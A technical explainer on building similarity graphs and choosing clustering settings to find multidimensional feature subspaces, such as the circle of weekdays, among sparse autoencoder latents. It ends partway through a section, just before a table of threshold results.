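# Graph construction and spectral clustering choices for finding sparse autoencoder latent subspaces

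## Why cluster the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and what are the steps?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into simpler parts. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. These vectors, called activations, are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction across many neurons.

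The autoencoder searches for those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors plus a constant:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each of the n units is a latent. fᵢ(x) is the latent's activation on that token, and the unit vector dᵢ is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and n is its width. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a sparsity penalty, which is λ times either the number of active latents (an L0 penalty) or the sum of their activations (an L1 penalty). The average number of latents active on a token is also called L0.

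Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such directions. Dictionaries have since grown much larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from 16,000 to a million latents and L0 targets between 10 and 150. It uses "latent" for what the autoencoder learns and "feature" for a concept that the language model itself represents. The reason to cluster latents is that one feature may correspond to several of them.

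### Features with more than one dimension

A latent can express one thing in varying amounts. That may be enough for "this text is in Korean", but not for the seven days of the week, which form a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around a circle, which spans two dimensions.

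Two dimensions that often occur together may not form a single two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues rule out two cases. A feature is separable if its coordinates split into statistically independent parts. Their example is latitude and longitude, which every place name has but which, in their account, can't be predicted from each other. A feature is a mixture if it splits into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds when each breed has its own direction. A multidimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates makes it separable or a mixture. A full circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, so the two are not independent, and because no straight line contains more than a small fraction of its points.

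The days are a less clear case than the circle. In both models they sit at the seven corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, and a line through two corners contains two of the seven days. Someone could fairly describe that as a mixture of seven one-dimensional features that never co-occur. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed using continuity to decide between the two descriptions. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on Mistral 7B, and found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday while phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday. In practice, Engels and colleagues replace the strict definitions with two numerical scores that allow degrees of reducibility.

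### Why a plane gets many latents instead of two

Engels and colleagues argue that a dictionary will use more than two latents for the days, even though any two non-parallel directions in their plane span it. With only two, both latents would have to be active to reconstruct a typical point, and the sparsity penalty applies to both. If many latents point in different directions around the plane, one or two nearby latents can reconstruct each point. A wide dictionary should therefore learn many directions in the same plane. Neighbouring directions will then have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones), so an algorithm that groups similar directions should collect them.

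The incentive to use more latents can be calculated for N latents spaced evenly around a unit circle. The hardest point to reconstruct is midway between two neighbours, where one latent alone leaves a squared error of sin²(180°/N). This is 0.5 for four latents and 0.017 for 24. Suppose each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. With four latents, activating a second one removes the error and lowers the total loss to 0.2. With 24, activating only one is better, and the loss is about 0.117. Under an L1 penalty, the gain from adding latents is smaller. Reconstructing the midway point exactly needs activations that sum to 1.41 with four latents and 1.01 with 24, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few latents added.

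Engels and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data by training autoencoders on points drawn uniformly from a unit circle. With two latents, both fired on every point, and the decoder's constant b had to shift the reconstructed circle into place because activations cannot be negative. With ten latents, the constant was roughly zero, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents fired on any given point. Any rotation of the ten directions would have worked equally well, so no particular set was the natural one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, repeated the experiment with 4, 8 and 24 latents. They found that each latent fired on a shorter arc as the number of latents grew, a pattern called tiling, and that the loss fell slightly each time.

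Michaud and colleagues also found a case where it fails. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2 instead of staying fixed at 1, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. In a plane, that means four latents at right angles, with cosines of 0 and −1, which a search for high cosines would never group together. They consider varying distance the more realistic setting because it corresponds to a concept being present more or less strongly.

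This is probably because of how the encoder works. A latent fires when the activation's projection onto the latent's encoder direction exceeds a threshold. On a circle, the activations that pass the threshold form an arc, which widens as the radius grows. A latent with a threshold of 0.45 covers 26 degrees to either side of its direction at radius 0.5 and 77 degrees at radius 2, so it cannot stay within a narrow range of angles as the radius varies.

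Dictionaries trained on real language models spread curved concepts over many latents. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, and that the latents in a family each cover part of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Individual latents preferred particular days. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and fired once a decade, while others represented the decade. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the dimension of the space that the concept occupies, so no small fixed group of latents accounted for a whole concept.

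The argument also assumes that latents sharing a plane point in very similar directions, and the evidence for this is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in several dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The values were well above what random directions would give, but few were extremely high. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined more closely, that neighbour was always dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens. So dense tiling of the 24-latent kind seems rare in these dictionaries, and a search for near-duplicates would miss most of the subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues doubt that similarity of direction is the right signal at all.

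### The procedure

Engels and colleagues turn the argument into a search with five steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions. This gives an n × n matrix, and it requires no text, only the trained dictionary.
2. Divide the latents into clusters by means of that matrix. In the simplest version, treat each latent as a node in a graph, join every pair, remove the edges whose cosine falls below a threshold, and take the connected components, meaning the sets of latents that can still reach one another along edges. Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and a nearest-neighbour graph for Mistral 7B.
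3. Reconstruct activations from one cluster at a time. Run the autoencoder on a large collection of activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and decode what remains. Skip the tokens on which no latent in the cluster fires.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the reconstructed points. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each pair of successive components gives a flat picture of the cloud.
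5. Test whether the cloud is irreducible, either by looking for a known shape such as a circle or by computing the two scores.

Step 2 produces only candidate clusters, but it limits what the later steps can find. If the clustering puts the Thursday latent in another cluster, step 3 drops Thursday's contribution and the circle may have a gap. If it adds fifty unrelated latents, their variation can push the circle out of the first few components, which are the ones people inspect.

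Engels and colleagues justify the threshold version by saying that the subspaces of different clusters will be approximately orthogonal by construction, since no direction in one cluster has a high cosine with a direction in another. But low cosines between individual latents do not guarantee separate subspaces when the latents within a cluster are similar to one another. For example, three directions in a plane could be at −17, 17 and 90 degrees. The first two have a cosine of 0.83 with each other, and the third has cosines of −0.29 and 0.29 with them. A threshold of 0.5 joins the first two and puts the third in its own cluster, although it lies in the plane that the first two span.

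The procedure worked on artificial data with a known answer. Engels and colleagues placed two unit circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and drew each point from either circle with equal probability. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on these points, and the latents that stayed in use lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other. Spectral clustering, using the angles between decoder directions and K = 2 clusters, separated the two sets of latents without error. Reconstructing from each cluster separately recovered the two circles almost perfectly.

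This test was about as easy as it could be because the planes were exactly perpendicular, the circles never appeared together, the radius was constant, and the researchers knew to ask for two clusters. In a real dictionary, the number of multidimensional features is unknown, and thousands of latents belong to none of them. The toy result shows that the steps work together, but it gives little guidance on choosing settings.

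### Seven latents on a circle

We can work out what each setting does using an idealised version of the days of the week. Suppose a dictionary has exactly one latent per day, and the seven decoder directions are unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle. Adjacent days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. Monday's latent has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's and Sunday's, −0.22 with Wednesday's and Saturday's, and −0.90 with Thursday's and Friday's.

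Most pairs in this perfect cluster are therefore dissimilar. Of the 21 pairs, only the seven between adjacent days have a positive cosine, and seven others point in nearly opposite directions. A ring of links from each day to the next holds the group together, so a clustering method can recover it by following chains of links but not by requiring all members to be similar to each other.

Real day clusters are not flat circles. When Engels and colleagues applied PCA to them, the clearest circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first was an "intensity" direction that all the days shared. A token that expresses its day more strongly lies further along this direction and also further from the centre of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. The shared part raises every cosine. If a fraction s of each decoder direction's squared length lies along the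 common axis, a cosine of c on the flat circle becomes s + (1 − s)c:

| Pair of days | Flat circle (s = 0) | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two apart | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Three apart | −0.90 | −0.43 | 0.05 |

If half of each vector's squared length lies along the shared axis, even Monday and Thursday have a slightly positive cosine, and the ring begins to look like an ordinary cluster.

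The cone also reduces the problem with varying distance. On a cone, the shared component grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. An encoder can subtract a suitable multiple of the shared component from that distance, so that a latent fires within a fixed range of angles at any intensity. The rings of points that Michaud and colleagues used were centred on zero and had no such axis, so their result may not apply to the days. Experiments would have to show whether training finds this solution on a cone, but the latents for single days in Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with it.

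Anyone who runs the procedure still has to choose:

- the affinity, meaning the number that says how strongly two latents are connected, which can come from decoder directions or from how the latents fire on text;
- the threshold τ below which an edge disappears, and the number k of nearest neighbours that each latent may keep;
- the clustering algorithm. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, fits a low-dimensional subspace to each cluster instead of building a graph;
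- the number of clusters K, which was 2 in the toy test, while the same 2026 paper ran its search at both 512 and 768;
- the trained dictionary, and how much a cluster must change in a second run or a second dictionary before it stops counting as the same one;
- a way to avoid the full similarity matrix, which for a million latents has a trillion entries;
- the test that a candidate must pass, and the random groups of latents to compare it with.

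## Which measure of similarity should connect two latents?

The affinity between two latents can be based on their decoder directions alone or on a record of when each one fires. Engels and colleagues used directions in both of their searches, while Bhalla and colleagues argue that firing patterns are the better signal. Each kind misses groups that the other can find, so the choice affects which concepts can become candidates.

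### Angles between decoder directions

Decoder directions have length 1, so the cosine similarity of latents i and j is the dot product dᵢ·dⱼ. Angular similarity rescales the angle between the two directions, θ = arccos(dᵢ·dⱼ), commonly as 1 − θ/π, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for opposite ones.

The two measures rank every pair in the same order. A threshold of 0.5 on the cosine and one of 0.67 on the angular version both cut at 60 degrees, so they keep the same edges, and each latent has the same nearest neighbours either way. The difference matters for spectral clustering, which uses the size of the weights and normally needs them to be non-negative. Since cosines can be negative, a researcher has to rescale them, set the negative ones to zero or take absolute values. On the flat circle of seven day latents, these options give very different graphs:

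| Pair | Cosine | Negatives set to 0 | 1 − θ/π | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent days | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Two apart | −0.22 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Three apart | −0.90 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated, perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With 1 − θ/π, Monday's latent has a higher affinity with an unrelated latent (0.50) than with four of the six other days. Its average affinity with the other days is 0.43. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine more than 0.05 from zero, so almost all pairs in a real dictionary are close to perpendicular and have this background affinity of about 0.50. If the shared "intensity" axis accounts for half of each direction's squared length, the three affinities between days rise to 0.80, 0.63 and 0.52, all above the background.

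Engels and colleagues write that they clustered GPT-2's latents by "pairwise angular similarities", but their pseudocode computes the cosine and they don't give a formula for angular similarity. Their toy test has latents on two circles in perpendicular planes. If the latents are evenly spread, 1 − θ/π averages 0.50 within a circle and is exactly 0.50 between circles. Groups that each combine half of one circle with half of the other have an average affinity of 0.58, so a method that favors high affinity within groups would choose them over the correct groups. Their clustering didn't make that mistake, which suggests that they used another formula or that the latents were unevenly spread. Anyone repeating the search should state the formula they use.

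A measure of shared subspace should ignore sign, as absolute cosine does, because a direction and its opposite lie in the same subspace. Absolute cosine would connect the ring of days more tightly than any other measure in the table. Its drawback is that it also connects two latents at opposite ends of a single axis, which together span only one dimension.

Two perpendicular latents can form a basis for a plane, but no function of the angle between them can connect them without also connecting thousands of unrelated pairs. This is Bhalla and colleagues' main objection to decoder similarity. Their theorem guarantees that a sparse decoder will recover a k-dimensional subspace when, among other conditions, every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane the limit is 1/3, so a dictionary that meets this condition would produce a graph with no edges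 at a cosine threshold of 0.5.

Dead latents, such as the near-duplicates that Michaud and colleagues found, are a smaller problem. They still have decoder directions, so it makes sense to remove them before building a cosine graph.

### Counting when latents fire together

Measures of co-activation use four counts for each pair of latents A and B. The count m₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both fire, m₁₀ the number on which only A fires, m₀₁ the number on which only B fires, and m₀₀ the number on which neither fires. The totals a and b are the numbers of tokens on which A and B fire, respectively, and T is the total number of tokens. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) defines the first five measures below.

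Suppose T is 10,000, A fires on 400 tokens and B on 200. If the two were independent, they would fire together on 8 tokens. The table compares that case with a pair that fires together on 100 tokens and a pair that never does:

| Measure | Formula | Together on 100 | Together on 8 | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dice | 2m₁₁ / (a + b) | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |
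| Overlap | m₁₁ / min(a, b) | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Simple matching | (m₁₁ + m₀₀) / T | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Phi | (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(T − a)b(T − b)) | 0.34 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Probability of A given B | m₁₁ / b | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability of B given A | m₁₁ / a | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(m₁₁T / (ab)) | 3.64 | 0 | −∞ |
| Ising coupling, two latents only | ¼ ln(m₁₁m₀₀ / (m₁₀m₀₁)) | 0.86 | 0 | −∞ |

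Simple matching is nearly useless for sparse latents because it counts tokens where neither latent fires as agreement. Two latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens, on different tokens, score 0.9998. Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. Choosing between them therefore matters only when the algorithm uses the weights themselves rather than just their order.

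Overlap works well when a specific latent is nested inside a general one, such as a Monday latent inside a latent for all days. But a latent that fires on 90% of tokens will have an overlap of about 0.9 with every other latent, and a few of these can connect the whole graph. Pointwise mutual information instead overrates rare latents. Two latents that each fire once, on the same token, score 13.3 in this example, far above the pair that fired together 100 times. The usual remedy is to require a minimum count.

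The conditional probability of latent A given latent B can differ from that of B given A, so the two values must be combined into one edge weight. Taking the larger gives the overlap coefficient again. Phi is the Pearson correlation between the latents' on/off values, and it's the only one of Li and colleagues' five measures that is zero for independent latents and negative for mutually exclusive ones.

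Even so, exclusion is hard to detect. The pair that never fires together has a phi of −0.03, close to the value of 0 for independence. Over 10,000 tokens, chance predicts eight joint firings, so seeing none is strong evidence of exclusion, because independent latents would produce that result only about once in 3,000 samples. Over 1,000 tokens, chance predicts 0.8 joint firings, and independent latents would have none 45% of the time. Real latents fire much less often than A and B, so they require more tokens. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on one token in 512, and an average pair needs about two million tokens for chance to predict eight joint firings.

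### Capture, shattering and dilution

Whether exclusion matters depends on how a dictionary represents a curved concept. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes and predict a different firing pattern for each.

In capture, a small fixed group of latents, no more than the subspace has dimensions, spans the concept's subspace. The whole group fires on every example, and all pairs are positively coupled. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch of the curve and the patches hardly overlap, so one latent stops firing as the next starts, and all pairs are negatively coupled. In dilution, several latents fire on each example, and the set changes gradually along the curve. Latents for the same region are positively coupled, and latents for distant regions are negatively coupled.

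Bhalla and colleagues summarise this with signed cohesion, the average over all couplings in the group, counting each positive coupling as +1 and each negative one as −1. Capture gives a value near +1 and shattering a value near −1. If seven latents, one for each day of the week, fired together only with their immediate neighbours, 7 of the 21 pairs would be positive and 14 negative, for a score of −0.33.

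Cosine similarity can miss capture, because the latents may be perpendicular. Jaccard similarity detects capture easily but misses shattering completely, because seven latents that each fire on a single day have a Jaccard similarity of zero with one another, as unrelated latents would. Cosine similarity can still recover the ring of days, since the latents for adjacent days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Engels and colleagues suggested combining the two measures, for example by taking the larger value. That seems sensible, although the scales differ. The pair that fired together on 100 tokens, more than twelve times as often as chance, has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.20, so a single threshold of 0.5 for both measures would discard it.

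Negative coupling is also ambiguous, because the latents in a mixture such as the dog breeds would exclude one another, as do latents for patches of a single curve. An affinity that uses exclusion can therefore group the right latents for the days, but it will also group the breeds, and only a test on the reconstructed points can distinguish the two cases.

### Ising couplings

To use both signs, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms point up or down. Let sᵢ be +1 when latent i is active on a token and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability proportional to

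exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how i and j depend on each other with all the other latents held fixed, and it is zero exactly when they are independent given the rest.

Holding the other latents fixed can reverse the sign of the coupling between two latents. For example, a text might contain a million tokens, of which 1,000 name a day. Latents A and B each fire on 333 of these day tokens and nowhere else, and they fire together on 10. If A and B are the only latents in the model, their coupling is +1.14, because they fire together about 90 times as often as chance predicts over the whole text. Adding a third latent that fires on all the day tokens changes the coupling to −0.85, because chance predicts 111 joint firings among those 1,000 tokens and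 there are only 10. Jaccard, phi and pointwise mutual information are computed from A and B alone, so by those measures the two still look mildly or strongly related. The Ising model can detect the negative relationship if the dictionary contains a latent like the third one.

Bhalla and colleagues developed the procedure on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of points from four of the shapes, and the autoencoders had 512 latents. The procedure runs as follows:

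1. Record only whether each latent is active on each data point, counting any activation above zero.
2. Fit the couplings by pseudo-likelihood. The exact likelihood needs a sum over all 2ⁿ patterns, so the method predicts each latent from all the others instead, much like a set of logistic regressions. A penalty shrinks weak couplings towards zero, and an information criterion sets its strength.
3. Group the latents with Louvain community detection, an algorithm that looks for densely connected sets of nodes, using the absolute values of J so that cooperation and exclusion both count as connections.
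4. Keep the groups whose activations have only a few large principal components.

On this data the coupling matrix split into blocks that matched the true shapes, and decoding from each recovered group reproduced its shape. The blocks were cleanest when the autoencoder could use roughly 8 to 16 latents per data point. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, a single shape broke into several blocks. Four shapes of two or three dimensions each need around ten latents in total, which may explain the range. This measure can therefore fail when a dictionary's L0 is too low or too high.

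### The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on latents from Llama 3.1 8B: decoder cosine, conditional co-activation probability, Pearson correlation of activation strengths, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. For each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), they used labelled examples to choose the top three latents. A measure succeeded if its 9 × 9 matrix had high values within concepts and low values between them. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most cleanly. The matrices for cosine and Pearson correlation did not show this pattern.

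This is useful evidence that latents for the same concept can point in unrelated directions, but it only weakly supports a ranking of the measures. The comparison uses nine latents, and only nine of their 36 pairs are within a concept. Bhalla and colleagues judged the matrices by eye and didn't count how many concepts each measure recovers from a full dictionary. They also give no formula for combining the two conditional probabilities into one affinity, so one of the two measures that did best is hard to reproduce.

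How Bhalla and colleagues chose their latents may also have put cosine at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the same study, they rank latents greedily by picking the direction that explains the most variance, subtracting its contribution, and then picking the direction that best explains the remainder. If they chose the three latents this way, each new one had to point away from those already chosen. On the seven-day circle, after Monday's latent, the adjacent days would explain 61% of what remains in the plane and the days two apart would explain 95%. The procedure would therefore choose Wednesday or Saturday, which have a negative cosine with Monday, and skip Tuesday and Sunday. A search over the full dictionary would still have the links between neighbours that connect the ring.

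Engels and colleagues also used cosine graphs of decoder directions alone to find a circle of months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and a circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* clusters decoder directions on the grounds that they show which latents write into similar subspaces of the model's activations. Cosine graphs can find some multidimensional features, but it is unknown how many they miss. Engels and colleagues list weak clustering among the possible reasons they found so few.

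### Running the Ising search on a full dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues ran the whole search with Ising couplings on one Llama dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 64. The search recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as measurement error and imprecision. They don't list the days among the recovered groups, and they don't report a matching search with cosine similarity on this dictionary.

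Bhalla and colleagues describe their fitting method only for the 512-latent autoencoders, which have about 131,000 couplings to estimate. With 32,768 latents there are about 537 million, and they don't say whether they first removed latents or restricted the pairs. Either step could change the groups. Their result shows that the search can produce meaningful groups, but they don't describe the method fully enough for others to repeat it at this size.

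*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a way to make a related calculation manageable on a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 27B. For each latent, the method first shortlists candidate neighbours by the correlation of their activations. It then runs a LASSO regression, which predicts the latent from its candidates and sets most of the coefficients to exactly zero. It keeps an edge only if each latent has a nonzero coefficient in the other's regression. To find stable edges, the procedure was repeated 30 times on fresh samples, each with a shuffled control. 57,047 edges appeared at least twice, of which about 3.5% are expected to be false, and 302 appeared every time.

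The most stable edges formed small groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and the phrase "has been". Edge strength was only weakly related to cosine similarity, which is consistent with Bhalla and colleagues' claim that firing patterns contain information that directions lack. But the smallest groups were mostly duplicated latents with high cosine similarity, so the two measures agree in the easy cases. The shortlist is also a problem for tiling, because a correlation filter would remove most of the negative couplings that identify a shattered curve. Two latents that each fire on one token in 512 and never together have a correlation of about −0.002, which is very unlikely to pass such a filter.

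Couplings also have a more basic limit. Bhalla and colleagues report that the absolute value of J gives well-defined groups under capture and shattering but not under dilution, and they present evidence that real dictionaries are in the dilution regime. They describe grouping latents after training as a workaround. Goodfire, the company behind the study, reports "clear success" with the search in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, but expects autoencoders designed to find such shapes to be more efficient.

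### Agreement with decoder geometry

Li and colleagues instead asked whether latents that fire in the same stretches of text also point in similar directions. They used a layer 12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. From these counts they computed Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi similarities, and ran spectral clustering on each.

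They scored each measure in two ways. The first was the mutual information, adjusted for chance agreement, between its clusters and those from a matrix of raw dot products between decoder directions. The second was how well a logistic regression could predict a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction. Phi scored highest on both. Its mutual information was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled labels, and its regression score was 74 standard deviations above a baseline with random directions.

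Those figures rule out chance, but they don't show that phi is the best measure for finding a circle of days. Li and colleagues' clusters are very large. With two clusters, one contains latents for code and mathematics and the other contains latents for English text. Adding a third mainly separates the English latents for short messages and dialogue from those for long scientific papers. All five measures found the code and mathematics group. A measure could do very well at this scale and still put the latents for the seven days of the week in different small clusters.

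The scoring also rewards agreement with the decoder. If the reason for counting co-activation is to find groups that the decoder directions miss, a successful measure should disagree with the directions on those groups, but doing so would lower its score here. Li and colleagues also found that pairs of latents with a higher cosine tend to have a higher phi, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0. Directions and firing patterns are therefore related at the level of single pairs too, though two latents for the same topic would show this pattern without sharing a subspace.

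### What counts as firing together

Every co-activation formula depends on first deciding how strong an activation must be to count, how close together two firings must be, and which tokens to include.

Bhalla and colleagues count a latent as active at any activation above zero, while Li and colleagues require more than 1. A higher cutoff removes weak, noisy firings, but it also narrows the region that each latent covers, so overlapping latents in the same dictionary can come to look mutually exclusive. For example, suppose that points are spread evenly around the earlier seven-latent circle, and that a latent's activation is the cosine of its angle to the point, or zero where the cosine is negative. Adjacent latents then have a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 with a cutoff of 0, 0.40 with a cutoff of 0.5 and practically zero with a cutoff of 0.9.

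A fixed cutoff also isn't comparable across dictionaries, because researchers rescale activations in different ways before training. Even within one dictionary, a cutoff of 1 removes any latent whose activation never exceeds 0.8. To count how many latents represent a shape in their artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues set each latent's cutoff at the 10th percentile of its non-zero activations and ignore latents that fire on fewer than 30 points. The same rule would work for building a graph.

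The window used to count co-occurrence can matter more than the similarity formula. Latents for Monday and Thursday may never fire on the same token, but both fire in a class timetable, so they can co-occur within a 256-token window. A window that long would help group the latents for days of the week, but it would also bring in latents for room numbers and teachers' names, because it measures shared topic. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who also cluster latents by co-occurrence, connect the idea to irreducible subspaces such as the days of the week. Counting co-occurrence on single tokens is a more direct way to find these subspaces, because the latents that reconstruct one activation vector must fire on the same token.

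Wide windows also make latents co-occur by chance more often. In Li and colleagues' dictionary, the average latent fires on about one token in 400. If its firings were scattered at random through the text, it would appear in 47% of 256-token blocks. The true share is lower, because real firings come in bursts and the cutoff of 1 removes some of them, but chance co-occurrence is still far more common than on single tokens. This favours phi, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, over the Jaccard and overlap measures, which don't.

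Special tokens can create edges between unrelated latents. Many language models receive a marker at the start of each text, and its activation is often unusual enough to make unrelated latents fire. Suppose two such latents each fire on a different ordinary token in a 1,000-token text, and both also fire on the opening marker. Their Jaccard similarity is 1/3, higher than that of the genuinely associated pair in the table of counts. An Ising field can't account for this, because the two latents do fire together. Excluding these markers and any padding before counting removes the problem.

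## How do a threshold and a neighbour limit change the clusters?

Once every pair of latents has an affinity, most of the edges must be removed. A threshold keeps only edges with an affinity of at least τ, while a neighbour limit keeps only the edges from each latent to its k most similar latents. The simplest searches then take the connected components as clusters, so a single remaining edge between two groups merges them.

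### Two ways to remove edges

Raising τ can only split components, so every cluster at τ = 0.6 lies inside a cluster at τ = 0.5. Thresholding the graph at many values of τ gives a tree of nested clusters, a method called single-linkage clustering.

A neighbour limit needs an extra rule because one latent can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. The Tuesday latent may be one of the two nearest neighbours of a "Shrove Tuesday" latent while having two closer neighbours of its own. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (Maier, Hein and von Luxburg, 2009) compares two rules. The symmetric graph connects two latents if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and the mutual graph connects them only if both are. Names for these graphs vary between papers, so they are called "either-way" and "mutual" below.

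Whether a threshold graph joins two latents depends only on those two latents, but in a neighbour graph it depends on every other latent in the dictionary, so it matters whether latents are filtered before or after the graph is built. If a live latent has a dead near-duplicate, like those that Michaud and colleagues observed, the duplicate becomes one of its k neighbours, and deleting the duplicate after building the graph does not add another neighbour in its place. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses the safer order, selecting the latents for a subject before computing their Jaccard co-occurrence in sentences or longer passages and then keeping each latent's strongest neighbours.

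### The search in Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues combined the two limits on a layer 8 dictionary of 65,536 latents, because they found spectral clustering difficult to run at that size. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each latent to the k = 2 latents with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. Turn every arrow into an ordinary edge, which gives the either-way graph.
3. Remove every edge with a cosine below τ = 0.5.
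4. Return the connected components as clusters.

The first step keeps at most 131,072 of about 2.1 billion pairs. After the second step, every latent has at least two edges, so every component has at least three members. Any cluster of two must therefore result from the threshold.

The recipe returned about 2,700 clusters with between 2 and 1,000 latents each. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them by eye, and the plots for each cluster took up to 20 minutes to generate. They found the circles of days and months, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. Both circles had regions that GPT-2's lacked: a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and seasons among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

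Engels and colleagues then varied τ and k. For each setting, they recorded the highest overlap between any new cluster and their days cluster, measured as the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either cluster. Changing k had little effect, while changing τ produced three regimes. At low values all the latents fell into one cluster, at medium values the days cluster was identifiable, and at high values each latent formed its own cluster. They describe the middle regime as reasonably stable.

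The small effect of k makes sense because, with τ fixed, a larger k can only add edges that pass the threshold. The graph therefore approaches the plain threshold graph, and if that barely changes the days cluster, few strong edges lead out of it. At low τ, a limit of two neighbours doesn't keep groups apart by itself. In the either-way graph, k = 2 gives each latent between two and four edges on average, and a graph with randomly placed edges forms a giant component once that average exceeds one.

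The test follows only one cluster, which came from k = 2 and τ = 0.5, so the overlap at those settings is 1 by construction. It measures whether other settings return the same latents, not whether those latents are the right ones. Other concepts may have their middle regime at different values of τ, or have none. The overlap can also be low when the cluster still contains all seven days. Losing one day lowers it to 0.86, while keeping all seven and gaining 50 unrelated members lowers it to 0.12.

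### Which circles survive a threshold

An evenly spaced circle of N latents stays connected when cos(360°/N) is at least the threshold τ. On the flat circle of seven days, adjacent latents have a cosine of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps all seven links and a threshold of 0.7 removes them all, leaving seven isolated latents. On a circle of twelve months, adjacent latents have a cosine of 0.87, so the circle stays connected at both thresholds. A search at τ = 0.7 could therefore find the months but miss the days in the same dictionary.

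The table gives the smallest number of evenly spaced latents that stay connected at each threshold τ, where an edge with weight exactly τ is kept. The last column covers the case where a shared "intensity" axis accounts for half of each direction's squared length.

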